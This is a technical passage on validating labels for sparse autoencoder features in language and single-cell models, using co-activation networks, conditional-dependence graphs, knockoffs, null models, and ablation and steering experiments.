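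Features for single words are enough to build an orderly co-activation network. Suppose an SAE for a transformer with random weights has one feature for "import" and another for "def". Both words are common in Python programs, so the two features would often be active in the same block of text. A network of such features would probably separate code from English prose, much as Li and colleagues' lobes do, although the model had learned nothing. Shuffled cluster labels and random directions cannot rule out the possibility that the structure comes from the text alone. Running the same clustering on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of it does.

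### Conditional-dependence graphs

Another approach is to remove indirect links while building the network. Two features are conditionally dependent if one still helps predict the other after accounting for all the remaining features. Suppose features A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with a general chemistry feature C, and 0.64 with each other. Their correlation after accounting for C is

$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB}-\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64-0.8\times 0.8}{0.36} = 0$$

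An ordinary correlation network would link A and B strongly, but a conditional-dependence graph would link each of them only to C.

With thousands of features, a program can't check every combination this way. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (2006) introduced a practical alternative, nodewise LASSO, which predicts each feature from the others while penalizing the use of many predictors. If $x_{it}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$, the program chooses the coefficients $\beta_{ij}$ that minimize

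$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(x_{it}-\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}x_{jt}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes nonzero coefficients, so most coefficients become exactly zero, and the features whose coefficients stay nonzero are the neighbors of feature $i$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neighbors. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) explains that methods of this kind usually assume normally distributed data. SAE activations are mostly zeros, so the result is only an approximation for features.

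*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML 2026, applies the method to SAEs for Gemma models. A program first screens for plausible neighbors, then runs LASSO for each feature, and repeats this on different samples of text and on shuffled data. The resulting graphs are sparse and stable, and many neighborhoods link features with related meanings. Neither similar directions nor ordinary correlations explain them well. Some of the structure appeared in both general web text and a biology dataset, and some appeared in only one.

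A preliminary experiment shows why repetition matters in such a pipeline. It used an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma-2-27b, drew 30 samples of text, and kept a link between two features only if LASSO selected each as a predictor of the other. Each sample also had a null trial, in which every feature's activations were shuffled separately.

| Link appears in at least | Links found | Links expected by chance | Estimated share that are false |
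| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 samples | 302 | 0 | 0% |

A single run would have been almost useless for separating real links from accidental ones. About 148,000 links appeared exactly once, compared with about 194,000 in the shuffled data. Requiring links to appear at least twice removed nearly all the accidental ones.

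But the remaining links are too sparse for much neighbor voting. With the 57,047 links that appeared at least twice, features average 0.87 neighbors, and at least 17,000 have none. The 302 most stable links connect only 227 features, many of which form tiny groups that seem to be duplicates. Most of the clear groups are grammatical, such as one for possessive pronouns and one for "has been", but some clusters in the largest group mix technical jargon, legal language and code.

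Stability also doesn't establish meaning. All 30 samples came from the same collection of text, so any regularity in that collection will recur, whether or not the model uses it. A feature for opening brackets and one for closing brackets would have a very stable link even if they did different things in the model. The null trials preserve only each feature's own activations, so links that reflect a shared topic also pass the comparison with those trials. LASSO removes the effect of a topic only if other features in the analysis represent it.

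Another difficulty is that an almost exact duplicate of a feature predicts it so well that LASSO may drop every other neighbor. The method would then keep only the duplicate, which is the least informative neighbor, and lose the ones that might have suggested a label.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs limit the share of false discoveries by pairing every feature with an artificial one for comparison. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it carries no information about the outcome being predicted beyond what the real features contain. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs to find SAE features of Pythia-70M that help predict whether a film review is positive.

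A classifier then receives the originals and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score, $W_j$, is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature is irrelevant, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are accidents. The method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

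$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

Here $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. With $q$ = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features, so at most 11 others could have had equally large negative scores. The guarantee applies to the average over many such analyses, so more than 10 percent of these 129 could be false.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 percent represent noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and a feature unrelated to sentiment may still be meaningful. The study also treated the activations as normally distributed and tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features.

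To build a network, a researcher could replace the reviews' sentiment with the activation of one feature and use knockoffs to select its neighbors. This would limit accidental links, but a well-supported neighbor could still have a different meaning from the feature.

### The label-recovery experiment

The most direct way to test neighbor-based labels would be to hide some of them, recover them by neighbor voting, and compare the results with those from a ranking by firing rate and from rewired networks. Genomics already has software for much of this. *Extending guilt by association by degree* (Ballouz, Weber and colleagues, 2026) documents a package that takes a network and a table of labels, hides a third of the labels at a time, and reports the AUC of neighbor voting and of node degree alone for each label. The nodes don't have to be genes, so the same calculation can be run on a network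 of model features.

For features, the labels need the most care. They should come from different text than the links do, and preferably from each feature's effect on the model's output. A researcher would group the labels into categories such as "chemistry" or "dates", with at least 20 features in each, and merge nearly identical features so that the vote on a feature's label doesn't just reflect its duplicates. It would also help to hide the labels that were hardest to write, since those features probably resemble unlabeled ones more than a random selection would.

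A firing-rate baseline should score each hidden feature by the fraction of labeled features with similar firing rates that are in the category. A degree baseline should do the same with features of similar degree. Ranking features from most to least active would be too weak a baseline, because it would score below 0.5 on a category whose members all fire rarely, even though firing rate helps predict membership.

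The researcher would then repeat the vote on many rewired networks and on networks rebuilt from activations shuffled within documents. If the real network does no better than firing rate, its links are unnecessary for the prediction. If it beats firing rate and the rewired networks but not the within-document shuffle, neighbors reveal a shared topic and probably little else. Only a category on which the real network beats all three would support a more specific inference. With 200 categories and a standard correction for multiple tests, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00025, which takes at least 3,999 null networks of each kind. Neighbor voting is fast enough to make this practical for rewired networks, but rebuilding thousands of networks from shuffled activations would take much more computation.

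Nobody appears to have published this experiment for learned features. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared graphs with simpler baselines, but they clustered features by type instead of recovering hidden labels, and each of their graphs described a single feature. Winnicki and colleagues compared a real feature network with the chapters of a textbook, an outside source, but they did not hide any labels or report results for rewired networks.

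### Do strict nulls discard real signal?

One objection to such strict tests is that important features may have many links because they are important. If a model uses a negation feature in many contexts, the feature's high degree reflects that use, but a degree-preserving null model factors it out. Correcting for degree can also remove real evidence about tightly connected groups, as it can in gene networks.

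A null model can also be strict in a way that doesn't suit the question. In a study of single-cell models, Kendiukhov looked for loops in the arrangement of genes. There were significantly more loops than in shuffled data in 11 of 12 layers for one lung dataset and in all 12 layers for the other two datasets. Compared with degree-preserving rewiring, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on which genes are nearest neighbors, but rewiring changes those neighbors, so the real and rewired networks should then have differed. Random rewiring tends to create many loops of its own, which may prevent the comparison from detecting real ones.

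A network that fails to beat a strict null may still contain information, but the test gives no reason to prefer its particular links to random ones, and label transfer depends on those links. For example, a negation feature's high degree may be good evidence that the feature matters, but it can't show whether the feature means negation or something else equally common.

Zietz and colleagues suggest using the edge prior as a starting probability when degree is relevant to the task, and correcting for it when it is not. Their results also suggest a way to decide. Degree predicted later links between coauthors with an AUC of 0.75, where the old and new networks had similar degrees. Degree in a gene regulation network compiled from the literature predicted links in one from systematic experiments with an AUC of only 0.59, not far above the chance-level result for protein interactions. A researcher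 could measure each feature's degree on two different collections of text. If the hubs in one are ordinary features in the other, their degree reflects the text more than the model.

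## Testing a neighbor-based meaning by intervention

Null models can show that a network's links carry information about labels, but finding out what a feature does in the model requires changing the feature and checking whether the effect fits its supposed meaning. If the neighbors of an unlabeled feature suggest chemistry, removing the feature should make the model worse at predicting chemical terms without affecting its predictions of most other words. Amplifying the feature should make the model use chemical terms in text about other subjects.

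Geneticists test predictions this way too, but each experiment needs living material and laboratory time, and an organism can adapt to the loss of a gene. A program can run a model twice on the same text, changing only one feature between runs, and repeat this for thousands of features.

The edit itself is simple. An SAE describes an activation vector as a sum of terms $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so the program subtracts that term to remove feature $i$, or adds more of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to amplify it. The comparison needs more care. Programs often pass the SAE's approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, with one term left out, to the rest of the model. As Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, explain, comparing that run with the unedited model would mix the feature's effect with everything the SAE failed to capture. They compare it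 with a run on the full approximation:

$$\Delta_i = \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i) - \phi(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\phi$ is the rest of the model, which turns the activation into a score for every possible next token. A negative entry in $\Delta_i$ means the feature had been raising that token's score.

### Steering with groups of co-activating features

The strongest case for co-activation comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They looked for groups of features that Gemma 2 2B uses to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of China is. For each prompt, they took the five most active features on every token in every layer and linked features in adjacent layers whose strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They then dropped features that are active on more than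 1 percent of tokens in general text, which excludes dense features, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a group.

Setting one group of features to zero and amplifying another can steer the model's answer. The model normally answers "Beijing" to a question about China's capital. With the China group set to zero and a Nigeria group amplified, it answers "Abuja". Replacing only the capitals group with a languages group changes the answer to "Chinese", and making both replacements changes it to "English". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

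| Task and method | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country facts, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, best single feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation, whole groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations, whole groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the groups did about as well on country facts, at 93, 97 and 92 percent. Removal alone also had specific effects. Without the China group, the model's most likely answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals but of the wrong countries, as expected if the group represents China.

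However, Deng and colleagues chose the groups partly by hand. For country facts, they tested candidate groups by removing them, and kept those whose removal changed the answers in the expected way. This didn't work for the other tasks, so they merged several influential groups instead. Because the effects helped define what each group meant, they can't fully confirm that meaning, although the steering tests did use differently worded questions.

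The comparison with single features also favors the groups, because the single feature was the one whose removal changed the model's predictions most, whether or not it changed them in the right way. The reported rates come from the amplification strength that worked best on the test questions. Replacing one country with another worked 96 percent of the time at that strength, but only 87 and 84 percent of the time at the settings just below and above it, hardly better than the single features' 83 percent. Deng and colleagues don't report whether they tuned the strength separately for single features.

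Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include control groups of features, either random or matched for size and firing rate. This matters little for the steering results, since amplifying a random group is unlikely to make the model say "Abuja". It matters more for the claim that a few groups have unusually large effects when removed, because removing any large set of active features might do a lot of damage.

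Hoang and colleagues ran this control on other tasks. In one, the model was given arbitrary labels for sets of words and had to apply them. For each task, they removed all the features that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples, then compared the result with removing each of 20 groups of the same size and similar activity. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, removing nine features cut accuracy on the labeling task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing a matched group left it at 94 percent on average. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more in all twelve combinations of task and SAE design, though the smallest difference was only 95.7 against 98.3 percent. Groups of features that are regularly active in the same task can therefore have a causal effect that their level of activity doesn't explain.

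Neither study shows that the links in a co-activation network are needed to find such groups. The prompts about capitals have only about 30 tokens, and the final country appears once. Two features that are each active only on the word "China" in such a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1, however differently they behave in other text. So the China group may be little more than the rare features active on that word. A useful control would be to put all those rare features into one group, ignoring the links, and test whether that group steers the model just as well.

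### Spain without a Spain label

The groups are good evidence that features that are active together can work as a causal unit, but they do not show that one member's label fits another. In many groups for country facts, the automatic descriptions shared a theme. But none of the descriptions in the groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain, some groups for the word "beautiful" contained features described as about Scotland, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming.

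No member of the Spain group was labeled "Spain", so a neighbor vote within the group could never have returned that label. Yet amplifying the group gave the right answer for Spain in 78 percent of cases. The intervention revealed a meaning that the labels missed, either because the descriptions were wrong or because the group's members represent Spain only together, as in Clarke's clusters for days of the week.

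Interventions can also suggest that a group's assumed meaning is wrong. When Deng and colleagues tried to replace "break" and "hide" with "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the group may represent words beginning with "s" rather than the verb "sink". Two answers are weak evidence, but the hypothesis is specific enough to test.

To test label transfer, a researcher would have to remove or amplify one member at a time and check the direction of the effect. Deng and colleagues removed members individually but recorded only how far the model's predictions moved. A large shift would show that a feature affects predictions on questions about China, but not that it represents China.

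### When a well-supported label fails

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests labels one feature at a time, using SAEs for two layers in each of two small Pythia models. It labels each feature with the next token that is most enriched when the feature is active. If "York" follows 0.1 percent of all tokens but 5 percent of the tokens on which a feature is active, its enrichment is 50. A label passes if the enrichment is above 4.

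This test rejected all 16 artificial features, which included random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real ones. These were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187, so almost any threshold would have separated them.

The harder test was to remove the feature and measure the loss, which is the model's prediction error. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the average increase in loss where the labeled token $C$ comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase everywhere else. The score is the difference between them, divided by its standard error:

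$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}(\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})}$$

The intervention supports the label if $S$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. Suppose removing the "York" feature raises the loss by 0.30 before "York" and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.08. The score is about 3.1, which supports the label. If the loss instead rises by 0.25 elsewhere, the score is only about 0.6, because removing the feature harms other predictions almost as much as predictions of "York".

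The study took the 150 most enriched features from each of four layers and could test 405 of these 600. Most of the others had labels that were too rare in the text set aside for the test. For 118 of them, the label was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Each tested feature had three control features with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels. The study also removed these controls to check whether doing so affected the original feature's token.

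| Intervention | Selected features supported | Matched controls supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal, both models | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Removal, smaller model only | 0.40 | 0.000 |
| Activation where the feature was silent | 0.65 | Not tested |
| Either removal or activation | 0.70 | Not tested |

The low control rate in the first row makes the passes credible. If 0.40 of the controls had passed, the 0.45 would be very weak evidence for the labels, because removing almost any active feature would have given about the same result. But more than half of these strongly enriched labels did not pass, which the control rate alone would not show.

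The control rate of 0.005 is low partly because at least two of a feature's three controls had to pass. When only the first control was used, the rate was 0.02, still far below 0.45. An earlier version of the experiment, before several changes to the method, gave rates of 0.46 and 0.07.

A label that fails this test may still be right, because the test can miss real effects. To estimate how often it does, the study removed directions chosen to influence the labeled token directly. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of them. Correcting the 0.40 for that miss rate would raise it only to about 0.44, but ordinary features may be harder to detect than directions chosen for their effect. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the opposite of the intended effect, so they could not validate the test there. The last row is perhaps the best summary, showing that 30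 percent of the labels had no support from either intervention.

The control features have different labels, so they are probably inactive in most places where "York" comes next, and removing an inactive feature changes little. The controls therefore rule out general activity as the explanation, but not the possibility that any feature active before "York" would pass the test. Neighbors in a co-activation network are active in the same places by definition, so a test of their labels needs controls that are also active there.

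These labels also had better evidence behind them than a topic label taken from neighbors would. Each came from the feature's own activations, the study chose the most enriched ones, and each was already a prediction about the next word.

### A test against gene experiments

Researchers can also check the features of single-cell models against experiments on real cells. Kendiukhov used data from CRISPR interference, a technique that suppresses one gene at a time, to test whether Geneformer's features reflect which genes control which others. The test covered 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) and 52 other genes, with 20 cells for each.

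For each suppressed gene, a program compared the features' activations with those in unaltered cells. If the features captured gene regulation, suppressing a transcription factor should change features whose main genes are that factor's known targets. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, even though 56 percent of the features in that layer matched pathways or other entries in biological databases.

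Three passes may be no better than chance. Kendiukhov gives no chance rate, but if each transcription factor had a 5 percent probability of passing by accident, we would expect 2.4 passes. With an SAE trained on cells from more tissues, five transcription factors passed, none of them among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself does not encode most of this regulatory information and that a better SAE would not have found it.

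The test could have missed some information about gene regulation in the model. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, which leaves few genes to compare with the list of known targets, and that list is incomplete. Both SAEs also had the same design. The test therefore found no good evidence that the model encodes regulation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, and a feature can learn this pattern without learning which gene controls the others. The pathway label then describes the genes accurately but is wrong if read as a claim about cause.

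### Redundant features hide effects

A failed intervention is hard to interpret when other features can do the same job, because removing only one of them may change nothing, as with the links between GPT-2's layers.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons why removing single features often misses real effects. An SAE may split one piece of information across several features, and the model may recover the same information at another token, where different features carry it. Later parts of a model can also compensate for a removal, which researchers call self-repair.

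Removing several features together can reveal effects that single removals miss. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes three features in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct with labels for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe and filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 completions, compared with none of 360 for five other sets of three features with a similar combined size.

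Part of the difference between suppressing one feature and suppressing three comes from the size of the edit, since the three directions together are nearly twice as long as one. In the paper, doubling the suppression of one feature to compensate produced the codes in 1 of 90 completions. The result also raises a problem for labels, because philosophy, disclaimers and wonder give no reason to expect an empty recipe.

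An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, so testing every combination is impossible. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method that takes less computation, which is to remove one set of components and then look for others that have become more important. If either of two features is enough for the model to name the right country, removing the second makes the model get the answer wrong only if the first is already gone. Co-activation neighbors would be sensible features to try first, and this use of the network doesn't depend on its labels.

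### Edits outside the model's normal range

An intervention can also produce activations that do not occur in ordinary text. The model's behavior may then reflect the disruption more than the feature. Zero is a normal value for most SAE features, because they are inactive on most tokens. But if a feature is always active on the word "China", setting it to zero there may produce a quite abnormal activation. The risk is greater for neurons and other units that are rarely at zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore compares setting a unit to zero with setting it to its average value, and treats each as a dose that may fall outside the normal range.

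Amplification makes this problem easier to see. The disclaimer feature in Qwen got its label from passages in which the model writes that it has no thoughts or emotions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that 87.5 percent of the model's unedited answers to questions about its identity contain such disclaimers. Amplifying the feature should have kept that share high, but the share fell to 34 percent at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. At the moderate strength, the model often wrote that it was deep in contemplation instead.

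This could mean that the label describes only part of what the direction does, or that the edit was too large. At the moderate strength, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. However, a standard check for broken text flagged none of the answers at that strength. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it gives clearer evidence. Suppressing it reduced the rate of disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as expected from the label, but every answer also switched to using "we". Almost 90 percent of those answers were intact, so broken text can't explain the change.

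Testing several intervention strengths helps to separate these explanations, because the result can depend on the strength. Deng and colleagues succeeded in replacing one country with another 96 percent of the time at the best strength, but only 54 percent at twice that strength and 22 percent at two and a half times. Researchers should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

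Interventions also need controls of equal size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such controls for parts of a vision model. Its control edits match the real ones in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed part computed. In the Qwen experiment, random directions of matching size produced the meaningless codes in 6 of 2,400 completions, so size alone does not explain the empty recipes. The random edits did make the text more repetitive, which is why the paper compares the kind of damage as well as the amount.

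### Broad effects and changing effects

Even a large, repeatable effect may not be specific. Removing Deng and colleagues' groups for verb transformations reduced accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 percent and on translation to 64 percent. Removing the groups for country facts did not affect accuracy on verb transformations and reduced it on translation only to 93 percent. The model clearly relies on the verb groups, but their effect on verbs is weak evidence that they are about verbs.

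A common measure of specificity is the effect on the intended target divided by the effect on everything else. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an intervention with a ratio near 1 is no different from general damage. Kendiukhov calculated this ratio for 50 well-annotated Geneformer features and found a median of 2.36 and a maximum of 114.5. The highest ratios are unstable because the denominator, the effect on other genes, was close to zero. For the same reason, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* replaced ratios with the standardized difference after one feature had a ratio of 1,644.

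A ratio above 1 may also result from how the features were annotated. Kendiukhov annotated each feature using the genes on which it was most active, then removed the feature and measured the effect on genes with that annotation. Removing a feature changes the model most directly where the feature is active, so those genes would probably show a larger effect whatever the feature did. A fairer test would compare target and non-target genes on which the feature is equally active.

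Side effects may be predictable from the network. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether simple statistics, including co-activation, can predict how widely the effects of steering a feature will spread. If they can, researchers could set aside features likely to fail a specificity test before running it.

The opposite mistake is to reject a feature because its effect changes between prompts. Hoang and colleagues found that few features push the model's output in the same direction every time. A feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text should raise the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and "Tuesday" in the next. Checking it against a fixed list of words would find no consistent effect, even though the feature helps with copying each time. For such features, the researcher has to work out the expected word for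 each prompt.

### Testing the borrowed label itself

None of these experiments starts with a label that came only from neighbors and asks whether the feature behaves accordingly. A direct test could keep the edit fixed and vary the label:

1. Give each unlabeled feature the label that its neighbors vote for.
2. Give it a second label, taken from a feature that is active in the same documents but is not a neighbor.
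3. Before any edit, write down which tokens each label predicts will become less likely if the feature is removed and more likely if it is amplified.
4. Remove and amplify the feature at several strengths, both alone and together with its closest neighbors, and score the two predictions on the same results.

Both labels of a feature are tested with the same edits, so differences in firing rate or edit size can't explain a gap between their success rates. Suppose the neighbor-based labels correctly predict the effects for 80 of 200 features. If the second labels succeed for 70, the links add little information beyond the topic, but if they succeed for only 10, the links do provide information about what the features do. Features for which both labels fail would remain undecided, since editing a redundant feature can have no effect even when its label is right.
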